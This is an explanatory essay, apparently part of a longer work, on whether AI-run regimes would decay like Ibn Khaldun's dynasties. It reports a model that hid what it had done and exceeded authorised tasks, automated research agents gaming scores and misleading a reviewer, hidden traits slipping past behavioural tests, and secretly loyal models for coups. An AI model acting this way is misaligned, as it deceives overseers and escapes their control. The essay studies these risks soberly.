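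The rest of the population might still rebel, and Ibn Khaldun's rulers initially needed asabiyya to make people submit. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an AI regime could instead watch everybody, if necessary with one AI system for each person. In 2022, renting chips with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. No government could afford that for a whole population, but the price of computing has fallen steeply for decades.

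A human ruler with an AI army is a more familiar case. His soldiers would be the clients that Ibn Khaldun's rulers wanted, with no claim to the throne and no relatives to promote. He could drive out his kinsmen without weakening his army. He would still die, though, and the army could split between his heirs unless he had settled who would command it next. If he had, the soldiers would obey even a great-grandson who despised the people around him and had no idea why anyone obeyed him.

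## How goals pass from one AI model to the next

A ruler who wanted an AI army to obey his family for centuries would have to decide whether ever to replace its models. Keeping the same weights might preserve the soldiers' goal, but the soldiers would never become more able, while his rivals built better ones. Only a ruler without rivals could safely keep the old models. Any other regime would have to replace them with new ones, called successor models, which would be the closest thing it had to heirs.

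A new AI model may start from an older model's weights, which training then adjusts. It may also learn from text that the older model wrote. The older model may even write the training code, choose the examples or test the result. A human father can likewise teach his son and supervise his education, but he can't give him a copy of his own brain to start from.

AI models already help build their successors, according to the companies that make them. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a post that September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher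 a few days, while people still set the priorities. Both companies benefit from making their models sound capable. Their reports also don't show how much the models influence their successors' goals, since a model could write most of the code for a training run without affecting the resulting model's goal.

### Can a model trust its successor?

An AI system that built its own successor would need some assurance that the successor would pursue the same goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examined what happens if the system requires a mathematical proof. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like floor tiles. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that trusting a later agent, in this setting, means being able to prove that all of its conclusions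 will be true.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will meet new situations and find proofs the agent hasn't found. So the agent has to prove in general that whenever T proves an action serves the goal, the action does serve it.

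A result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents this. For any statement P, and any T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

T can therefore prove that it is reliable about a statement only if it can already prove the statement. If T could prove its reliability about every statement, it would prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1, and so would be inconsistent. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent with consistent axioms cannot give its successor the general guarantee, even though the two reason in exactly the same way.

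The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with weaker axioms still, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. This looks rather like the decline of Ibn Khaldun's ruling family, though the cause is logic rather than upbringing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds, but they thought these solved only part of the problem.

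One reply is that an agent can trust its successor without proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts. Such an agent can be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without deriving any of them. Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Earlier and later versions of such an agent can agree more easily because both judge by the same starting beliefs.

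Without a proof that each successor will have the same goal, confidence that the goal will survive also falls with each generation, even if it starts high. If each model has a 99% chance of building a successor with the same goal, the chance that the goal survives 50 successions is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9%, it is about 95%. These odds would be poor for a regime meant to last thousands of years.

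Today's models don't use proofs to build their successors, and nobody can describe a neural network's goal precisely enough to prove anything about it. The available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train one model on another's output.

### What repeated copying loses

Some of the early experiments measured ability. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next generation, and so on. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations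 lost some of this gain and began to produce text that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the loss was minor.

The rarer something is in the text a model writes for its successor, the more likely it is to be lost. If a phrase occurs on average once in 10,000 sentences, and the model writes 10,000 sentences, the chance that the phrase never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, the successor never learns the phrase and cannot pass it on. A phrase that occurs on average a hundred times in the same text is almost certain to survive.

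This matters for goals because some of the most important decisions are rare. A regime's founders might have firm views about what to do if two heirs claimed the throne, but that might happen only once in a century. If an AI model learned from ordinary samples of its predecessor's work, those samples would probably include no examples of such rare decisions.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) measures the loss in a much simpler language model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. The researchers trained it on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and then only on its own output. Over twelve generations, it lost four in five of its rare words. Its perplexity on human text rose to 7.7 times its starting level for Darwin and 4.1 times for Melville. Mixing in any share of fresh human text stopped the decline, although a small share supplies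 only some of the rare words. For Darwin, a 10% share of fresh text alone contained 15% of the rare words, and a 50% share contained 60%.

Developers may not need fresh text if they keep the old text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. They trained each model from scratch and had it write stories to train the next one. The table gives the error in predicting the original kind of story for a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 9 million weights, and lower is better.

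| What each new model learned from | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's stories | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Only the previous model's stories, but more of them each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
| The original stories and all later ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |

In the middle row, the models still got worse without the originals, so the larger amount of text doesn't explain the result. The protection depends on keeping the text that began the series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so that text doesn't have to come from humans.

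Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out why this helps in linear regression, a simple method of fitting a relationship to noisy data. Every generation adds some error of its own. If new data replace the old, these errors add up in full, and after n generations the expected squared error is n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the total. Its error shrinks to 1/i of its size, or 1/i² once squared. The total is then the first generation's squared error multiplied by

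1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if the data are new each time and 1.55 times if they accumulate. After a hundred generations, the figures are 100 and 1.63. Keeping the old data has much the same effect as the founder's survival in the example of heirs who each kept 60% of what their teacher had. With the founder still alive, the loss happened once and then stopped.

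The protection was weaker for pictures. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues did the same with models that generate faces, the error still rose slowly though they kept the original photographs, and minor details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

A regime would therefore have to store the founding model's training data as well as its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model doesn't hold its training data word for word. Someone with only the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3 does not have the 36 trillion tokens it was trained on. A model that had escaped from its developers could copy its weights exactly, but it would have to train any offspring entirely on text it had written itself.

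### Traits that pass unnoticed

A successor could predict text well and still pursue a different goal, so other researchers have tracked particular traits from model to model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give one model, the teacher, an instruction saying that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else. A second model, the student, trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers cats.

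The student usually has to start from the same base model as the teacher, or from one that behaves very similarly. This is partly explained by a result that Cloud and colleagues proved. If the two start with the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher by the measure used in the teacher's training. A student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pick up the teacher's other traits too.

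Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In the open models they tested, it appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers if the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% if the prompt was empty. The rate before training was 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues had their most reliable results with OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies there.

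*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment from one generation to ten. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. Each copy produced lists of numbers, which they used to train a fresh copy of the original model. That model then produced the numbers used to train the next generation. When asked to choose an animal, the three owl-trained copies always named an owl. The models trained on their numbers did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers.

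Most of the loss came at the first step. If every generation had kept 55.6% of the preference, the tenth would have named an owl about 0.3% of the time. After the first step, each generation kept roughly 90% on average. More may have been lost at the first step because the teachers had learned their preference from text about owls, whereas later models learned it from numbers. Ibn Khaldun expected a steep loss in every generation, which did not happen here.

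The owl preference also became harder to see. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never named an owl in 180 answers. But the models' internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. The researchers then took the difference in activity between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original's activity while it answered. When they added it strongly enough, the original named owls in about 19% of its answers, again without a system prompt. An institution that judged its successors only by their behaviour could therefore approve one that had inherited a trait the institution didn't want.

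These three lines were not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because most of their teachers' replies passed the filter. In another line, where hardly any passed, the preference disappeared. A preference for owls is also very different from a plan to keep a dynasty in power.

### When a trait grows

In Ibn Khaldun's theory, each generation of heirs has less of what made the founder successful. With AI models, a trait can also become too strong. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism. They then trained each generation on the previous one's output.

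In most of their experiments, each generation started from the initial model, which lacked the trait, and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers. The traits usually faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, a mystical way of talking lasted for 20 generations without getting stronger. When the models learned from whole documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Where traits did grow, the models tended to write less coherently, and one line of optimistic models ended up replying with almost nothing but lucky emojis.

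The results changed when Roe and colleagues used preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the better of two answers. They always counted the latest model's answer as better than the initial model's. Traits often grew round after round, sometimes to the top of the scale, when each generation also continued from its predecessor's weights, and the answers stayed fairly coherent. When each generation started again from the initial model, traits grew in only one configuration, and that growth stopped after the second round.

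A model that imitates its predecessor can at best match it, but preference training moves a model away from its starting point. These changes accumulate when each new model starts from the previous one's weights. Roe and colleagues worry about companies that keep updating one model on their users' ratings, because people may prefer a model that agrees with them. A ruler who kept retraining his AI officials on his own approval would similarly risk turning them into flatterers.

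The models tested had at most 70 billion weights and answered only 12 questions for each trait, so nobody knows whether the largest models would behave the same way. But the comparison is more useful for Ibn Khaldun's question than a count of generations, because the growing and stable lines differed mainly in where each new model started.

### A successor that fell short

Outside such experiments, developers change the data and methods as well as the model, so a successor may differ from its predecessor for many reasons. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the plan, according to a Reuters report cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

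GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking with people. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in being less likely to give up when a task became hard. The two changes could be connected, because a model that doesn't give up may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, but the reports don't establish a cause. They also give no rates, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model was.

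Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI shelved the release but will keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. A dynasty could pass over a bad prince, but it couldn't raise him again from childhood. OpenAI's remedy still depended on tests that caught the problem and on the company's willingness to miss its release date.

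### Can AI correct its successors?

If AI models could find and repair such faults themselves, a regime might not need people to supervise the succession. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and try it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not train the small model to imitate themselves or another stronger model.

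The best-scoring methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from repeated trials. The humans submitted an idea after at most eight hours and could not revise it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat.

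In another experiment, closer to a model training its own successor, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

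This is impressive for a less capable model, but the result is limited. The early version already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for a score on the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%, so some of the gain may not extend beyond the audit. The audit covered the ten known faults, so it provides little evidence about whether Sonnet 5 passed on tendencies of its own.

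Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods the researchers reported as their best came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

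A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to know what to test for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a series of AI agents in which each helps to align the next. An agent might sabotage the work, or the agents and their human colleagues might fail to find a solution and know it. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that honest research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. The next agent would then be misaligned, and its makers would be sure that it was aligned. They think this is likely where success depends on judgement and nobody can easily check the answer. Chen and colleagues accept the point, and chose faults for which good tests already existed.

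### Back to the founder's original

An AI model can inherit goals from the model before it or directly from the first model, depending on what the developers have kept and where they start each round of training. If they train each model only on the previous one's output, the goals pass down somewhat like they do in Ibn Khaldun's ruling family, from one generation to the next. If they also build on the previous model's weights, some traits may grow out of control. If they have stored the first model's weights, data and tests, each new model can learn from those directly.

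The return can't be complete, though. A larger model, or one with a different design, can't start from the old weights because they wouldn't fit it. Hidden traits also don't pass easily between different base models. This would protect the successor from inheriting some unwanted traits, but the regime couldn't rely on hidden traits to pass on the goal. The founder would have to teach it through text, examples and tests. Something might be lost each time, but the loss would not build up.

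The founder would also become a worse judge. Sonnet 5 and the model it corrected were close in ability, but after twenty generations the original might not understand what its descendants were doing, let alone whether their reasons were right. A regime could keep the gap in ability small by having each model inspect the next. But a mistake in one generation would then affect every later inspection, and the chance of preserving the goal would fall over generations, as it does when each succession has a 99% chance of preserving it. The regime could also require each successor to pass both the founder's tests and its predecessor's. In the experiments that followed a line of models over many generations, the later models were not designed to be more capable than the earlier ones, so the results cannot show how long the founder's tests would remain useful.

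## Whether secure power would weaken an AI regime

Even if every new model kept the founder's goal, an AI regime might still decline for some of the reasons Ibn Khaldun gives, because not all of them depend on heirs. The men who conquer a city can stop making an effort or get out of practice within their own lifetimes. No AI system has ruled a country, so claims about this rest mostly on argument. Evidence exists only on narrower questions, such as how neural networks lose skills and what happens to experts who work with AI.

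### Goals that can be completed

Ibn Khaldun's conquerors relax because they have what they fought for. An AI system could also have a goal that it can complete, such as taking the capital. Once the capital falls, that goal gives the system no reason to do anything more, even to hold the city. But if the goal is to keep the founder's family on the throne for as long as possible, there is always another year to secure, so success never removes the reason for effort. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues allow for both kinds of goal, expecting an AI-run institution to carry on until something outside stops it or "until the values in question imply that they should stop".

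A system with a completable goal might not stop as soon as it achieved it. If it assigned a 99% probability to having taken the capital, and more scouting would raise that to 99.5%, it would keep scouting unless it also gave weight to saving effort. A founder who wanted it to stop would have to specify what probability is high enough.

The conquerors also relax because they want other things, such as gardens and fine clothes. Finnveden and colleagues point out that most people always have some other desires, including survival and status, while designers might be able to build AI systems that pursue only one goal. A system whose only goal was to protect the dynasty would not neglect it for luxuries.

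A system with two goals, such as protecting the dynasty and enriching its subjects, could behave more like the conquerors. During the conquest, 10,000 extra soldiers might cut the yearly risk of overthrow from 2% to 1%. Once the main enemies had gone, the same soldiers might cut it only from 0.02% to 0.01%, a hundredth of the earlier reduction. The system would sensibly spend the money for those soldiers on its subjects instead. This would be a mistake only if the system had underestimated the threat, though it would look like complacency to an outsider.

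These conclusions follow from what the goals mean, but only if the system pursues its goals consistently. Nobody has tested the conclusions on a system with lasting power.

### Skills that nobody uses

Comfort and disuse would not weaken an AI soldier, because a model's weights stay the same unless someone retrains it. After a century in storage, it would fight as well as on its first day, whereas a horseman gets worse if he doesn't ride for ten years. A neural network usually loses a skill because it has learned something else, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, when they found that a small network that had learned to add one to a number lost that skill while learning to add two.

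An invented model with two weights shows how training on a second task can damage performance on the first. The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. In the first task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 10. Training starts with both weights at zero and raises them equally, to 5 and 5. In the second task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 8. The second weight has no effect here, so training changes only the first, from 5 to 8. On the first task, the model now outputs 13 instead of 10.

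Weights of 8 and 2 would have given the right answer to both, so the model could have kept both skills, but the second round of training did nothing to preserve the first. If the developers had mixed examples of the first task into that round, training would have found the weights that suit both.

How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, compares two ways of training a language model with 3 billion weights on new tasks, such as mathematics. In one, the model imitated answers from elsewhere. In the other, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and training made the correct ones more likely. The model was then tested on unrelated things it could already do. For the same improvement on the new task, it lost more of its old abilities when it learned by imitation. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement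 learning mostly strengthens answers the model might have given anyway, so its behaviour changes less. The model was small, but the experiment is direct evidence that an AI system can lose abilities while successfully learning others.

An AI army that spent fifty years directing traffic, and was regularly retrained for that work, might lose its ability to fight. If the regime had saved the old weights or training examples, it could use them to limit the damage. But it would have to discover the loss before an enemy exploited it, which would mean testing a skill that nobody had needed for fifty years. Simulated wars would help, but only against the kinds of enemy their designers had thought of.

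The saved soldier would also be trained only for the wars of its own day. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, describes a similar problem in ordinary software, which programmers call bit rot. An unchanged application may fail on a new version of Windows. The usual fix is to keep updating the application, but each update to an AI model risks erasing some of what it learned earlier.

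### Hanson on decay without rivals

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, that updating causes a decay of its own and that a lack of competition hides the decay. He says that armies are often bad at fighting after a long peace, and that nobody can tell until the next war comes. Government agencies can last for decades in the same condition because they have no rivals to expose their poor performance. This closely resembles Ibn Khaldun's senile dynasty, which stands until somebody attacks it.

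Hanson, who spent nine years as a software engineer, thinks software is the best-understood case of decay. Engineers divide a large program into parts that depend on each other as little as possible. When customers want something new, a programmer changes one part and usually has to make matching changes in others. Those parts then have to keep matching, so the next change takes more work.

The work of changing a program can grow quickly. Suppose each change requires an average of 0.5 further changes elsewhere, each of which requires another 0.5, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 changes. If the average rises to 0.9, the total becomes 10, and if it reaches 1, the changes never end. Programmers can tidy up the structure, but Hanson says this works less well the second time, and that companies eventually throw away nearly all large programs and start again. This can happen even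 if the program is stored without error, so the error correction that protects an AI system's weights would not prevent it.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson extends the argument to institutions. Legal systems, firms and empires seem to become more complicated and harder to change as they age. An industry with many firms can keep improving because new firms replace old ones, but a world government would have nobody to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether it would decay. He ends by asking whether global governance is more like an industry or a single firm, and whether keeping it simple would be enough to prevent decay.

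Hanson's evidence is stronger for some steps of his argument than for others. He cites economic research for the claim that industries with very few firms innovate less. He accepts that old firms are no more likely to die than young ones, claiming only that they grow more slowly. For states, he later added the study by Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a state's risk of ending rises over roughly its first two centuries. But almost all those states had neighbours who could attack them, so the study cannot show what happens to a state without any, and Hanson's argument about a world government rests on analogy.

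He also has a simpler explanation for the decline of empires, which doesn't depend on luxury or a lack of rivals. In *Cycles of War & Empire*, also on Overcoming Bias, he argues that founders win because they are exceptionally cohesive, so later generations should drift back towards the average, as the heirs of talented company founders may do. A reader objected that this explains why cohesion falls but not why it rises again. Exact copies of an AI system would not drift in this way, but if the system had won partly by luck, copying it would not preserve that luck.

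### Replies to Hanson

Callard suggests that people could all stop changing things, so that no institution would fall behind. Hanson replies that such a society would be like Shangri-La, happy until outsiders arrived and overwhelmed it. But a regime that already ruled the world might have no outsiders to fear. One of Hanson's own examples supports Callard. Code for working with matrices (tables of numbers) still runs after decades because mathematicians don't change the definitions. A world regime could try to keep its surroundings almost as stable, which would also prevent Lemire's bit rot. A regime with rivals could not, so the lack of competition that worries Hanson would also make Callard's remedy possible.

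Another remedy is to rebuild from scratch, as software companies do. Hanson says Google rewrites practically all its software every three years. An empire can hardly rebuild its army and courts that often, but AI systems might do so with little effort, using the stored goal as a guide. They would still have to understand what the old parts were for. If the goal was mixed up with the rest of the system, part of the goal might be lost in the rewriting.

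The regime could also create competition inside itself. Hanson recommends deciding the rules of a contest and then leaving the contestants alone, as a sports league does with its teams. The regime could have several AI systems compete to run each province and give the job to whichever did it best. Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems might be equally good at practical tasks whatever their ultimate goals, in which case loyal systems would not lose to disloyal ones. Competition would be harder to use with an army, because a contest serious enough to keep it in practice might produce a winner strong enough to threaten the regime, as successful generals threatened the rulers Ibn Khaldun described.

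Even if the regime decayed, it might not fall. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution that watched everyone else would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or leaving for space. A slow and wasteful regime might still manage that. Hanson's argument is therefore a reason to expect poor government, but not necessarily the end of the regime.

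Hanson has since become more worried about the opposite case, a world government that works well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, another Overcoming Bias post, he thinks a government might become competent enough to run the world through futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to predict which policies would achieve them. If that government's goal were to last as long as possible and please its residents, it might prevent rivals from arising while the population gradually shrank towards extinction. He adds in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on the same blog, that weak government may be a big reason past societies had to compete and adapt. A competent government with a bad goal could make a society worse more quickly. An AI regime with a fixed goal would be an extreme case of this.

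### AI in the place of clients

People might also keep power themselves and have AI systems do the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, points out that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders, and people to keep the economy going. If AI systems loyal to him alone could do all these jobs, he would not need anyone's support, and could even replace the allies who had helped him to power. The report concludes that such a leader could stay in power indefinitely.

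Such systems would be the clients that Ibn Khaldun's rulers wanted, but Forethought's argument is about future technology. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

The ruler might still depend on whoever built the systems. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could order his AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could build the same loyalty into later ones, including those controlling military robots. A head of state who bought such robots would be in the position of the Abbasid caliphs, whose Turkish guards turned out to have interests of their own. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

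Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If such rules held, a ruler would still need people who could refuse to cooperate.

### Human heirs

Suppose the rules fail and one man rules through loyal AI systems. His human heirs may still grow up spoiled, like the princes in the *Muqaddimah*. An AI army would not desert a spoiled heir as human soldiers might, and it might cost little to maintain. The effect of the heir's weakness on the regime would then depend on whose orders the army followed.

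If the AI systems obeyed whoever ruled, an heir's character would affect what the regime did more than whether it survived. A lazy heir might let the founder's plans lapse, while a kinder one might free the prisoners and hold elections. The regime would end only if an heir ordered something that ended it, such as disbanding the army or handing it to a favourite. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution of this kind as stable against everything except certain people's decisions. Anyone who wanted to change it would try to influence those people. A vizier in fourteenth-century Fez needed soldiers as well as a child sultan, but with obedient AI systems he would need only the child's trust.

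The founder could prevent this by ordering the systems to follow his own instructions whatever his descendants wanted. Their softness would then hardly matter, but they would only be figureheads, like the later sultans of Qalawun's family in Egypt, except that the systems holding the real power would not die or be bribed.

An heir might also lose control without anyone planning it. If he relied on AI advisers for every decision, he might gradually become unable to tell good advice from bad. He would still give the orders, but they would in effect be whatever the systems recommended.

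### What people lose when they rely on AI

There is some evidence that people lose skills in this way, though it comes from hospitals rather than ruling groups. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

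The researchers compared unassisted examinations from about three months before the change with those from about three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
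| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practiced for almost 28 years on average. But they found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and the fall in the average number of adenomas could have been due to chance.

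The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients differed and that adjusting for this may not have removed the whole effect. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study counted 1,382 examinations after the change, with and without AI, compared with 795 before it.

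Other evidence is mixed. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when an AI system was helping them. This suggests how a habit of looking less carefully could form, but it does not show that the habit lasts. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about work by Okumura and colleagues, describes their findings as a reassuring signal.

Even if the Polish result is right, a loss of unaided skill does little harm while AI help is available. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A ruler with good AI advisers might likewise govern better than his grandfather did alone. He would need his own judgement mainly when the advisers were wrong or somebody had tampered with them.

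The Polish doctors are more like the founder than his heirs, since they had learned their skill before the AI system arrived. An heir who had always had AI advisers might never learn to govern without them. The founder could make his children govern a province without AI for a few years, as a substitute for the hard upbringing Ibn Khaldun valued. Occasional practice later in life might not be enough, though, because the doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI when their results got worse.
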